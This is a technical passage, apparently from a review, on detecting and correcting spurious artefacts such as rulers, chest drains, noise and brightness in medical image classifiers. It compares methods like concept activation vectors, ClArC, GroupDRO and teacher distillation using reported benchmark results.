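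This happens because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. Suppose a heatmap has only four regions. A ruler in the top left gives the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0), and a ruler in the bottom right gives (0, 0, 0, 1). Cosine similarity is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap, so it is 0 for these two, even though the network relied on a ruler both times. The edge of a black circle lies in roughly the same place in every picture, so the heatmaps that highlight it resemble each other.

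### Clustering relevance inside the network

LRP also assigns a relevance to every neuron between the output and the pixels. In a convolutional network such as ResNet50, each layer's neurons form channels, and each channel applies one filter at every position in the image. Pahde and colleagues took the highest relevance in each channel and clustered the images by these values. A channel that responds to rulers then has a high value whether the ruler is at the top or the bottom of the image.

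This time the images with rulers formed a group. The same method found band-aids among the nevi, and reflections and skin ink among benign keratoses, another harmless growth. It also worked for artificial brightening, a diffuse artefact that no heatmap could have outlined. The X-rays that Pahde and colleagues had brightened formed a clear group in a VGG16 network trained on CheXpert.

An artefact doesn't always produce an outlying group, though. In HyperKvasir, images showing the endoscope's insertion tube clustered together but did not stand apart from the rest. The same happened in heart-rhythm recordings when Pahde and colleagues added static noise to half of the cases of one disease. If a network relies on an artefact very often, doing so is its normal behaviour. An outlying group may also share a rare but valid sign of disease rather than an artefact, so someone with medical knowledge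 has to inspect the groups.

Pahde and colleagues also clustered neurons instead of images, then looked at the images most relevant to each neuron. They found neurons for rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. The ruler neurons contributed to predictions of both melanoma and benign keratosis. Brightness was hard to spot this way because slightly bright X-rays look unremarkable to a person.

Developers who already have a suspicion can search for neurons by typing a word. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the image patches that activate each neuron most strongly. They pass these through a separate CLIP-type model, which converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, and average the results. The match between a neuron and a search term is

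match = similarity(neuron, term) − similarity(neuron, empty text)

Dreyer and colleagues searched a network trained on everyday photographs for "watermark" and found neurons that respond to text printed over a picture. They also inspected neurons that matched none of their expected terms. Some of these responded to palm trees or watermarks, and the network used them to recognise oxen. The researchers have also applied the method to a melanoma classifier. The search depends on the CLIP-type model having learned the concept, so it would probably work better for rulers than for the noise of a particular scanner.

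### Testing a suspected cue

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces OSCAR, a method for testing whether a network relies on a particular attribute and where in the image the evidence lies. OSCAR compares three networks: the one being tested, a baseline trained on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are balanced, and one trained to predict the attribute.

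For each network, OSCAR divides every heatmap into the same regions and ranks them by their average relevance. Each region's median rank over all test images gives one overall ranking per network. The main result is a partial correlation:

ρ = correlation(e_test, e_attribute)

Here e_test and e_attribute are the parts of those two networks' rankings that the baseline's ranking can't predict. A high ρ means that the network under test and the attribute network tend to rank the same regions highly, beyond what the diagnosis would explain.

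The study used the patient's sex as the attribute, not rulers or scanners. In 10,000 CheXpert X-rays, nearly all the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and nearly all those without it were men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers split the images. It fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced.

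In a parallel test on photographs of faces, where hair colour correlated with gender, the correlation became negative instead of settling near zero. The researchers tentatively took this difference as a sign that the cues were localised in faces and diffuse in X-rays.

They also found that a simple classifier could predict sex from the networks' internal features. Its AUROC was 0.92 for the network trained on the most unbalanced X-rays and 0.91 for the balanced baseline, although the baseline did much better on the patients who broke the pattern. A network can therefore contain information about an attribute without relying on it for the diagnosis. Likewise, being able to identify a scanner or hospital from a network's features does not prove that the network uses that information for the diagnosis.

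OSCAR requires a label for the suspected attribute, so it can't find an unknown artefact. It also requires images that roughly line up, as chest X-rays do but photographs of moles with rulers in varying positions don't. Knowing the suspicious regions did little to help correct the X-ray networks. When the researchers damped those regions, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. The same treatment raised this accuracy from 21% to 75% in one of the face networks.

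### Representing an artefact as a direction

Once developers have some images with the artefact and some without, they can look for a direction in the network's activations that represents it. This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV). The usual way to obtain one is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets of images at a chosen layer. The classifier's weights are the CAV. An alternative, the pattern-CAV, is

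h = covariance(a, t) ÷ variance(t)

where a is the list of activations and t is 1 for images with the artefact and 0 for the others. With labels of this kind, h is simply the average activation with the artefact minus the average without it.

These two directions can differ. In an invented example with two neurons, a ruler raises the first neuron's activation by 1, while the room's lighting raises or lowers both activations equally, by much larger amounts. The best way to detect a ruler is to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels the lighting, so the classifier's weights are (1, −1). But adding a ruler changes only the first activation, so the pattern-CAV is (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier's weights for finding affected images and the pattern-CAV for correcting the network. Removing the direction (1, −1) would also change the second neuron's activation,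 which rulers don't affect.

To find more images with the artefact, they calculate a bias score for each image x by projecting its activations onto the CAV:

s(x) = h · a(x) = h₁a₁(x) + h₂a₂(x) + …

With the weights (1, −1), an image with activations of 5 and 4 has a score of 1, and one with activations of 4 and 4 has a score of 0. Developers sort the images by score, check the highest-scoring ones that have no artefact label, correct the labels and recalculate the CAV. After a few rounds, they have labels for most of the affected images without looking at the whole collection.

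Pahde and colleagues measured how well the scores separated images with an artefact from those without. The table shows the AUROC at the 4th and 10th of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers, for CAVs and for the best single neuron:

| Artefact | CAV, 4th layer | CAV, 10th layer | Best neuron, 4th layer | Best neuron, 10th layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Ruler | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
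| Black circle | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Timestamp | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Pacemaker | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Extra brightness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

In the last row, no single neuron at the 4th layer was much better than chance at detecting the extra brightness, but a direction, which combines neurons, detected it perfectly. The scores also exposed labelling errors. Some of the highest-scoring images among those labelled as having no ruler or pacemaker did have one.

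A CAV can also help locate an artefact within an image. Pahde and colleagues multiply each activation by the matching component of the CAV and pass these products back to the pixels with LRP. The products add up to the bias score, so the resulting heatmap shows which pixels raised it. Keeping only the strongest pixels turns the heatmap into a mask.

The best masks for the timestamp had an overlap of 0.68 with the true outline (measured as for the CAMEO masks). The best overlap for the black circle was only 0.16, because the networks responded mainly to its border. The best layer for locating an artefact was not always the best for finding affected images. Brightness has no outline, so the CAV can identify the affected X-rays but can't provide a mask.

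### How deep in the network an artefact appears

Developers have to choose a layer at which to calculate a CAV, and the type of artefact may affect which one works best. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* reports an experiment with ResNet-18 networks trained to detect pneumothorax on CheXpert. One network learned from ordinary X-rays. For the others, the researchers added an artefact to every X-ray with a pneumothorax and to none without. The artefact was either faint random noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random position.

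The researchers then measured how confident probes were at successive layers. With noise, confidence was far higher than in the ordinary network from the earliest layers, but with squares it didn't rise much above the ordinary level until later layers. The researchers' explanation is that a network can detect noise from simple, low-level features but needs further processing to distinguish a square from everything else in the picture.

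Pahde and colleagues' results for CAVs partly fit this explanation. At the 4th layer, brightness was fully detectable but pacemakers were not. However, band-aids and rulers, which are also localisable, were almost perfectly detectable at that layer. This suggests that depth depends more on how complex the artefact looks than on how much of the image it covers. A pacemaker, with its metal case and thin wires among ribs, looks more complex than a brightly coloured patch. The comparison is indirect, because one study measured confidence in the disease label and the other how easily a classifier could recognise the artefact.

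Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real artefacts in MedCLIP. For pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, confidence stayed low until block 13 of 16. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax. For patients without one, it stayed below 0.25 but was higher in those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues consider this late rise consistent with a localised artefact.

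The evidence is weak, because confidence rose at the same depth for pneumothorax patients who had no drain. The collapsed lung itself could therefore explain most of the rise. The structure of the network may also contribute, since confidence rose at block 13 for enlarged hearts too. The AUROC was only slightly higher with drains (0.84) than without (0.81).

The comparison of two makes of scanner is inconclusive, for the reasons given earlier. So far, diffuse and localised artefacts have shown a clear difference in depth only in convolutional networks with artificial artefacts, so developers correcting a real artefact still have to try several layers.

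### Four ways to correct a network

Pahde and colleagues compared four remedies. Two train the network further with a penalty for relying on the artefact, and two change its activations without more training.

| Remedy | What developers need for each image | Further training | Suitable for diffuse artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | A mask of the artefact | Yes | No |
| RR-ClArC | A label: artefact present or absent | Yes | Yes |
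| P-ClArC | The same label | No | Yes |
| Reactive P-ClArC | The same label | No | Yes |

For the last three, developers need the labels only for the images from which they calculate the CAV.

**RRR**, short for "right for the right reasons", uses the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels. This gradient measures how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. RRR adds the following to the ordinary training error:

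penalty = λ × Σ (m × ∂ log f(x)/∂x)²

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for image x, and the sum covers all pixels. The mask m is 1 on the artefact and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty falls as the network becomes less sensitive to the artefact's pixels. The weight λ balances removing the artefact's influence against classifying the training images correctly. If the artefact were a change in brightness, the mask would cover the whole image, and the network would be penalised for using any pixel.

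**RR-ClArC** applies the same idea to activations. ClArC stands for class artifact compensation, the name that Anders and colleagues gave to their group of methods for correcting a network with a model of the artefact. The penalty is

penalty = λ × (∇f(a) · h)²

where ∇f(a) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activations a, and h is the CAV. The penalty is zero when a small step along the CAV would leave the prediction unchanged. It doesn't matter where in the image the artefact lies, or whether it has a location.

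**P-ClArC** projects the CAV out of the activations each time the network classifies an image. If v is the CAV scaled to a length of 1, and z is the average activation of images without the artefact, the new activations are

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

The method sets the activation along the concept activation vector (CAV) to its average for clean images and does not change the activation in any direction at right angles to it. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the strong assumption that the network represents all other concepts in those directions.

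**Reactive P-ClArC** makes this change to the activations only when a condition is met, for example when the bias score indicates that the image contains the artefact.

Anders and colleagues also proposed a version that adds the artefact's direction to the activations of images from other classes and then continues training. This is like pasting rulers into images of every class, except that it changes the activations instead of the pixels.

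### How well the remedies worked

Pahde and colleagues tested the remedies on networks trained with the three artificial artefacts described earlier: the black circle, the timestamp and the extra brightness. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy on the clean and biased test sets. The uncorrected figures differ slightly from those given earlier because, for a fair comparison, they come from a network that was trained further without a penalty.

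| Remedy | Circle, clean | Circle, biased | Timestamp, clean | Timestamp, biased | Brightness, clean | Brightness, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 28% | 97% | 62% | 81% | 44% |
| RRR | 84% | 51% | 97% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 86% | 76% | 97% | 96% | 82% | 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82% | 59% | 83% | 92% | 72% | 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% | 60% | 97% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

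RR-ClArC was the best remedy for all three artefacts in this network. It almost eliminated the effect of the timestamp and the brightness, with no loss on clean images. But every brightened X-ray had the same kind of artificial change. Real scanners also differ in contrast, noise and sharpness, and a single direction may not capture all these differences.

Which remedy works best depends on the network. In VGG16, RRR raised accuracy on images with the black circle from 25% to 73%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 64%. Both lowered accuracy on clean images from 85% to 82%. For brightness, where RRR couldn't be used, RR-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy on biased images from 53% to 82%.

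RRR normally requires somebody to outline the artefact in every affected image, so Pahde and colleagues also tried masks made automatically from CAV heatmaps. In VGG16 these worked almost as well as exact masks for the circle, with an accuracy of 70% to 73% on biased images. In ResNet50 they were less effective, at 43% to 44% compared with 51% for exact masks. In VGG16, even masks that covered little more than the circle's border produced most of the benefit, presumably because the network had been using the border.

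Measures of success don't always agree. RR-ClArC raised ResNet50's accuracy on images with the circle by 48 percentage points, but the share of the heatmap's relevance on the circle dropped only from 55% to 42%. The black surround takes up much of the picture, so some relevance will probably fall on it in any network.

Pahde and colleagues also calculated how often a small step along the CAV would raise the score for the affected class. For the timestamp in ResNet50, RRR left this measure unchanged even though accuracy on biased images rose by 20 points. Penalties based on heatmaps or gradients also call for caution because, as Anders and colleagues point out, other researchers have shown that a network's heatmaps can be altered almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions. Accuracy on biased images is the most direct evidence that a correction has worked.

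### Collateral damage

P-ClArC reduced ResNet50's accuracy on clean endoscopy images from 97% to 83%, and on clean X-rays from 81% to 72%. It reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. Pahde and colleagues attribute such losses to the projection also removing valid signs of disease that the network represented in directions close to the CAV.

For example, a hypothetical network adds two activations and flags a lesion as melanoma if the sum exceeds 2. Irregular colour raises both activations, while a black circle adds 3 to the first one only, so the CAV is (1, 0). The first activation averages 1 in clean images, so P-ClArC sets it to 1 in every image.

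| Image | Activations | Sum before | Sum after P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical melanoma | 2 and 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Less obvious melanoma | 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mole | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mole with a black circle | 3 and 0 | 3 | 1 |

The correction fixes the false alarm in the last row. But the first activation also contained information about colour, and without that information the network misses the less obvious melanoma.

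Reactive P-ClArC would change only the last image and classify all four correctly. This matches Pahde and colleagues' results for ResNet50, where the reactive version had the same accuracy on clean images as the uncorrected network for all three artefacts. VGG16's accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

The reactive method still removes valid information from images that contain the artefact. If the less obvious melanoma also had a black circle, its activations would be 5 and 0.5, and the method would reduce their sum to 1.5 and miss the melanoma. This helps to explain why the reactive version reached only 60% on skin images with the circle, compared with 87% on clean ones. The method also depends on detecting the artefact correctly. A faint ruler that doesn't raise the bias score enough would still influence the prediction, and a clean image with a high score would lose valid information.

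The projection seems to have been incomplete as well as damaging. With ordinary P-ClArC, ResNet50 did better on endoscopy images with the timestamp (92%) than on those without it (83%). If the projection had removed the timestamp's whole effect, the two figures should have been about equal. The timestamp probably still biased the model towards a diagnosis of disease and happened to offset part of the damage.

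Pahde and colleagues note that changing the activations of a finished network can suppress a bad strategy but doesn't help the network learn a better one. Further training with RR-ClArC can help, because the network still has to classify the images correctly while the penalty discourages it from using the artefact, so it can learn to rely more on the lesion. However, developers need access to training data and have to choose the penalty's weight, λ. If λ is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the penalty can suppress valid features along with the artefact.

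### When one direction isn't enough

The ClArC methods hardly helped a Vision Transformer, a more recent type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them with each other. The table shows its accuracy on biased images:

| Remedy | Circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 42% | 25% |
| RRR | 59% | 54% | Not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 31% | 42% | 31% |
| P-ClArC | 30% | 43% | 32% |
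| Reactive P-ClArC | 30% | 42% | 32% |

The CAVs at the transformer's last layer identified images with these artefacts with an AUROC of at least 0.97, so poor detection does not explain the result. RR-ClArC also reduced the network's sensitivity along the CAV to 0.00, as designed, but the artefacts continued to mislead the network almost as much as before.

A likely reason is that the transformer represents each artefact in several directions. One direction can be enough to detect a timestamp, while the timestamp still affects the output through the others. RRR doesn't depend on finding the right direction, which may be why it helped more. However, it lowered accuracy on clean skin images from 81% to 77% and doesn't help with brightness. None of the four remedies therefore corrected a diffuse artefact in the transformer.

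## Training so that the artefact stops predicting the disease

Developers can also make an artefact less useful for lowering the training error. They can change how often each kind of image appears in training, redefine the error, or correct the network's output afterwards. None of these methods requires an outline of the artefact, so in principle they apply to brightness and noise as well as to rulers.

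### Balancing the groups

An artefact and a diagnosis together divide the images into four groups. The invented skin clinic had 300 melanomas with a ruler and 200 without, and 50 moles with a ruler and 450 without. Resampling makes the groups equal in size. Developers can repeat images until every group has 450, so that each mole with a ruler appears nine times on average. They can also discard images until every group has 50, which leaves 200 of the original 1,000. Either way, rulers no longer predict melanoma in the resampled images, but the network still has only 50 different moles with rulers to learn from, and it may memorise them.

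Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) keeps the images as they are and changes the goal of training. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all images, while GroupDRO lowers the error of the group that is doing worst:

training error = the highest value, over all groups, of the group's average cross-entropy

The table compares a network that uses only the ruler with one that answers 50% every time:

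| Group | Images | Error, ruler only | Error, always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 300 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Melanoma without ruler | 200 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Mole with ruler | 50 | 1.95 | 0.69 |
| Mole without ruler | 450 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Average over all images | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours a network that relies on the ruler, with a loss of 0.54, over one that predicts a 50% chance of disease for every image, with a loss of 0.69. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead. Relying on the ruler gives a loss of 1.95 on that group, much higher than 0.69, so a network can only do well by learning something about the lesions.

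GroupDRO can fail when a large network memorises its training images. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that once a network fits every training image, its error is close to zero in every group, so GroupDRO has nothing left to correct. The network still does badly on new images from the rare groups. GroupDRO worked when they also discouraged memorising, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

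Both resampling and GroupDRO need an artefact label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, needed artefact labels only for a small validation set. They trained one network in the ordinary way and used its mistakes as a substitute for the missing artefact labels, giving the training images it got wrong more weight when training a second network.

If the first network in the skin clinic followed the ruler rule, it would misclassify the 200 melanomas without a ruler and the 50 moles with one. Counting each of these images 3.7 times would make melanomas 62% of the weighted images both with and without a ruler, so the ruler would no longer help predict melanoma. The method fails if the first network's mistakes don't reflect reliance on the ruler. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the first network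 may overfit its training data and so make few mistakes to learn from. Mislabelled and unusually difficult images would also gain weight, whether or not they have a ruler.

All three methods need some images that break the pattern, such as a melanoma without a ruler or a mole with one. If the training set had none, there would be nothing to repeat or reweight.

### Mixing images together

Some developers alter or combine training images to make any single cue less reliable, which they can do without labelling the artefacts. CutOut blanks out a random region. MixUp blends two whole images and their labels, so a mixture of 70% melanoma and 30% mole gets a melanoma label of 0.7. CutMix pastes a patch from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.

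CutMix can break the link between a small artefact and the diagnosis. Suppose a patch from a diseased X-ray contains a hospital's logo and covers a quarter of a healthy X-ray. The combined image has the whole logo but a label of only 0.25. Other patches cover up a logo or come from a part of the image without one. If the diseased X-ray instead has noise throughout, a quarter of the combined image is noisy and the label is again 0.25, so the amount of noise still matches the label.

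Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh note in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that a random patch may also hide the only evidence for the label, because signs of disease are often small and confined to one place.

### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

Boland and colleagues developed a method in which a "teacher" network, trained on a small set of clean images, guides a "student" trained on a large biased collection. Their earlier experiments had shown that artefacts affect a network's confidence well before its last layer, so the teacher guides the student at intermediate layers too:

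1. Choose a small set of images with equal numbers of each class and no artefact, and keep them out of the student's training data.
2. Train the teacher on this set and freeze it. Then train probes that predict the diagnosis from its intermediate layers.
3. Train the student on the biased images, with a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher at these layers and at the final output.
4. After each pass through the data, hold the student's layers fixed and update its probes, so that they reflect what each layer now contains.

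The penalty at each layer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student gives a disease the probability p and the teacher gives it q, the penalty is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The penalty is zero when the student and teacher agree. If noise makes the student 95% confident at an early layer where the teacher is only 60% confident, the penalty is 0.33. The teacher could not have learned to associate the noise with disease, so the penalty applies to any confidence the student gains from the noise alone.

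Boland and colleagues had to guide the student model at its intermediate layers, because it relied heavily on the artefacts when they applied the penalty only to its final output. Applying the penalty at five randomly chosen layers worked about as well as applying it at all 17.

### Squares and noise compared

To compare this method with others, Boland and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to detect pneumothorax on 2,914 CheXpert X-rays and malignant lesions on 1,120 ISIC images. They added one of the three artificial artefacts from their experiment on network depth: a randomly placed square, a fixed square or noise. They varied the artefact's prevalence, meaning how closely it matched the diagnosis in training. In the test images, the artefact was equally common in both classes.

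Their main measure was the disparity in true positive rate, which is another name for sensitivity:

disparity = difference in sensitivity between diseased images that fit the training pattern and diseased images that break it

Here, the images that fit the pattern are those with the artefact. If a network flags 90% of diseased images with a square and 20% of diseased images without one, the disparity is 0.70. The table shows the disparity at 95% prevalence. The last row is for a network trained on images without artefacts.

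| Training method | CheXpert, random square | CheXpert, fixed square | CheXpert, noise | ISIC, random square | ISIC, fixed square | ISIC, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.912 | 0.939 | 0.703 | 0.861 | 0.959 |
| MixUp | 0.693 | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.757 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| CutOut | 0.636 | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.439 | 0.579 | 0.946 |
| CutMix | 0.142 | 0.325 | 0.975 | 0.134 | 0.311 | 0.922 |
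| Rotating and flipping | 0.813 | 0.779 | 0.899 | 0.549 | 0.205 | 0.935 |
| GroupDRO | 0.702 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.967 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.673 | 0.946 | 0.982 | 0.505 | 0.793 | 0.946 |
| Teacher | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.372 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary, clean data | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.409 |

CutMix removed most of the disparity for randomly placed squares but none of it for noise in X-rays. A disparity of 0.975 means the network found nearly every noisy pneumothorax and missed nearly every noise-free one. GroupDRO and Just Train Twice helped somewhat with random squares but not at all with noise. Only the teacher method substantially reduced the disparity for all three artefacts.

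Disparity doesn't count false alarms, so a network that flagged every image would have a disparity of zero. The teacher method's AUROC shows that its student did not do this. When every diseased training X-ray had noise and no healthy one did, the student's AUROC was 0.733 on ordinary X-rays from the Boston database, compared with 0.461 for an ordinary network and 0.737 for one trained on clean CheXpert images.

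The comparison favours the teacher method in two ways. Only that method used a set of clean images, equal to 20% of the original training data. Boland and colleagues also ran the other methods with their inventors' recommended settings, without tuning them, although GroupDRO depends heavily on how strongly developers discourage the network from memorising training images. So few images broke the pattern that a network could easily have memorised them.

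The rival methods improved at 75% prevalence. GroupDRO's disparity for random squares in X-rays fell to 0.114, though the teacher method's was lower, at 0.061. For noise, the disparity was 0.364 with the teacher method and 0.445 with ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

### Why noise is harder, and what artificial artefacts leave out

Noise reaches every part of the image, so cutting, covering or flipping doesn't remove it. A network can detect it in its earliest layers. Noise also damages the evidence for the disease. The network trained on clean X-rays had an AUROC of 0.754 on clean test images and 0.709 on noisy ones, and Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise hides useful texture.

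On skin images, the network trained without artefacts had a disparity of 0.409 for noise, although it could not have learned to associate noise with cancer. Some of the disparity for noise may therefore not come from a shortcut. The student's disparity for noise on skin images was only 0.077, perhaps because it had seen noisy images in training. The teacher method worked less well against noise than against squares in X-rays, but not in skin images.

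A small amount of clean data can be enough. A teacher trained on only 56 skin images substantially reduced the disparity. The teacher can also be trained on images from another hospital, but it then needs more of them. A teacher trained on about 400 X-rays from Boston produced a worse student than one trained on about 140 from CheXpert.

A few overlooked artefacts in the teacher's images can do more harm. Boland and colleagues added each artefact to between 5% and 15% of the teacher's diseased X-rays. Random squares made little difference even at 15%, but noise and fixed squares noticeably worsened the student's performance at 5%. This is a serious weakness when artefacts are diffuse, because people choosing the teacher's images often can't see them. Taking all the teacher's images from one scanner might help, if that scanner had produced enough images of the disease.

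The artificial squares also had no connection to the patients, unlike real devices. If developers excluded every X-ray with a chest drain from the teacher's training set, the teacher would be trained only on untreated pneumothorax and might fail to detect a partly healed one. One kind of noise also cannot reproduce all the differences between real scanners. Boland and colleagues tested a subtler artefact, a slight deformation in computer-generated brain scans at 65% prevalence. The teacher method reduced the disparity, but it remained larger than in a network trained on unbiased scans.

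### Real artefacts in skin images

GroupDRO did better in a study of real skin artefacts. Bissoto and colleagues used it on the version of ISIC 2019 described earlier, where most artefacts' correlations with the diagnosis reverse between training and testing. They grouped images by diagnosis and by which of seven artefacts they contained, such as "malignant, with dark corners and a ruler". This gives 2⁷ × 2 = 256 possible groups, of which more than 90 contained training images.

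With the strongest correlations, GroupDRO raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.68. Bissoto and colleagues also edited the test images, replacing the skin around each lesion with random coloured noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame. GroupDRO and the editing together gave an AUROC of 0.74. But the editing alone raised an ordinary network's AUROC above 0.72, so GroupDRO added little once the background was gone. The ordinary network must have learned useful signs of melanoma, even though it had mostly relied on artefacts when they were visible.

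The gains did not carry over reliably to four other collections. GroupDRO helped on one that shared the dark corners in the training images, and the full procedure helped on one that shared the ink. Neither did better than ordinary training on a dermoscopic collection with a different style of ruler. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore a known set of artefacts but had not learned to rely on the lesion in general. GroupDRO also lowered performance on the ISIC test images when the original correlations were weak.

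The settings are also hard to choose. GroupDRO reached 0.77 with the edited test images when Bissoto and colleagues chose its settings using the test data, which a developer cannot do in practice. A validation set from the same source as the training images has the same shortage of cases that break the pattern. Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately kept this shortage when they compared several correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and found that it made the choice of settings unreliable.

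### Unlearning an artefact

Adversarial unlearning removes information about the artefact from the features a network uses for diagnosis. A second classifier learns to detect the artefact from those features, while the network's earlier layers learn to produce features that support the diagnosis but make the second classifier fail. If the second classifier fails because the features no longer contain information about the artefact, the diagnosis cannot depend on the artefact.

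Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, tested two versions of this idea and a hybrid. One, called Learning Not to Learn, reverses the training signal from the second classifier, so that the earlier layers change in the direction that increases its error. The other, Turning a Blind Eye, pushes the second classifier's answers towards equal probabilities. For a ruler that is either present or absent, it penalises

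−½ ln(p) − ½ ln(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of a ruler. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when p is 50%, and rises to 1.20 when p is 90%.

They trained on 35,574 ISIC images, which they altered to create a strong bias. In one experiment they removed every benign lesion with ink and added 20 varied copies of each malignant lesion with ink. They did something similar for rulers. The test used the 130 lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed with and without ink, and for the second experiment they pasted rulers into the unmarked photographs. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over six training runs:

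| Training method | Ink experiment, no ink | Ink experiment, with ink | Ruler experiment, no ruler | Ruler experiment, with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

All three versions reduced the harm from both artefacts without noticeably lowering performance on clean images. They did so even though no benign training image had ink, which would have left GroupDRO with no group of inked moles to learn from. However, each AUROC compares lesions that all have the artefact or all lack it, so, as with some of the scale bars, it would not detect a shift that raised every marked lesion's score equally.

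Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also applied unlearning to differences between imaging devices, a partly diffuse artefact. They used image size as a substitute for device labels, which the images lacked. With one type of network, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUROC from 0.768 to 0.857 on Asan, a collection of ordinary photographs, but with another, ResNet-101, it lowered the AUROC on all five test sets. These results are too inconsistent to recommend a single method for device differences.

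### Separating the artefact from the disease

Feature disentanglement gives the disease and the artefact separate parts of the network's final features. Müller and Berens compared several ways to do this. Their networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the disease and two for predicting the artefact. A penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the two pairs.

They measured dependence in three ways. Distance correlation is high when images with similar values in one pair of numbers also have similar values in the other. Mutual information measures how much one pair reveals about the other, and another network has to estimate it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the distributions of the two pairs differ. MMD seems a poor choice here because identical pairs would receive no penalty, even though each could be predicted exactly from the other.

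One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, where the misleading feature was the patient's sex. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. For the eye scans, Müller and Berens created a diffuse artefact by weakening a narrow band of fine detail across the whole image. In both tasks, 95% of the training images fitted the misleading pattern. The table shows the AUROC when the test images had no such pattern (balanced) and when 95% of them broke it (reversed):

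| Training method | Lung fluid, balanced | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and resampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
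| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Resampling alone produced nearly all of the improvement for lung fluid. For drusen, adding distance correlation raised the reversed AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent between training runs. These results are encouraging evidence that developers can correct a diffuse artefact if they know which images have it, although the artefact tested was the same artificial change in every affected scan.

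Resampling worked, but it did not remove the artefact from the features. After resampling, a simple classifier could still detect the artefact in eye scans from the two disease numbers with 80% accuracy. Combining resampling with distance correlation reduced this to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model whose features still reveal an artefact may perform worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

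The mutual information method took 76 minutes to train on the eye scans, compared with 10 minutes for distance correlation with resampling and 5 for ordinary training. The methods brought little benefit for drusen until the artefact matched the diagnosis in about 90% of training images. Müller and Berens caution that they corrected one known feature at a time, and that a network may switch to another shortcut once the first is removed.

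### Correcting the output for each group's disease frequency

Kina and Petersen propose correcting the network's output without changing its features. Ordinary training calibrates a network separately for patients with and without a chest drain, each to its own rate of disease. The correction adjusts the output for both groups to the same rate.

Suppose half of the training images show a pneumothorax, and a drain appears in 75% of the diseased images and 25% of the healthy ones. Among images with a drain, 75% then show a pneumothorax, and among those without, 25% do. The adjustment is simplest in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p:

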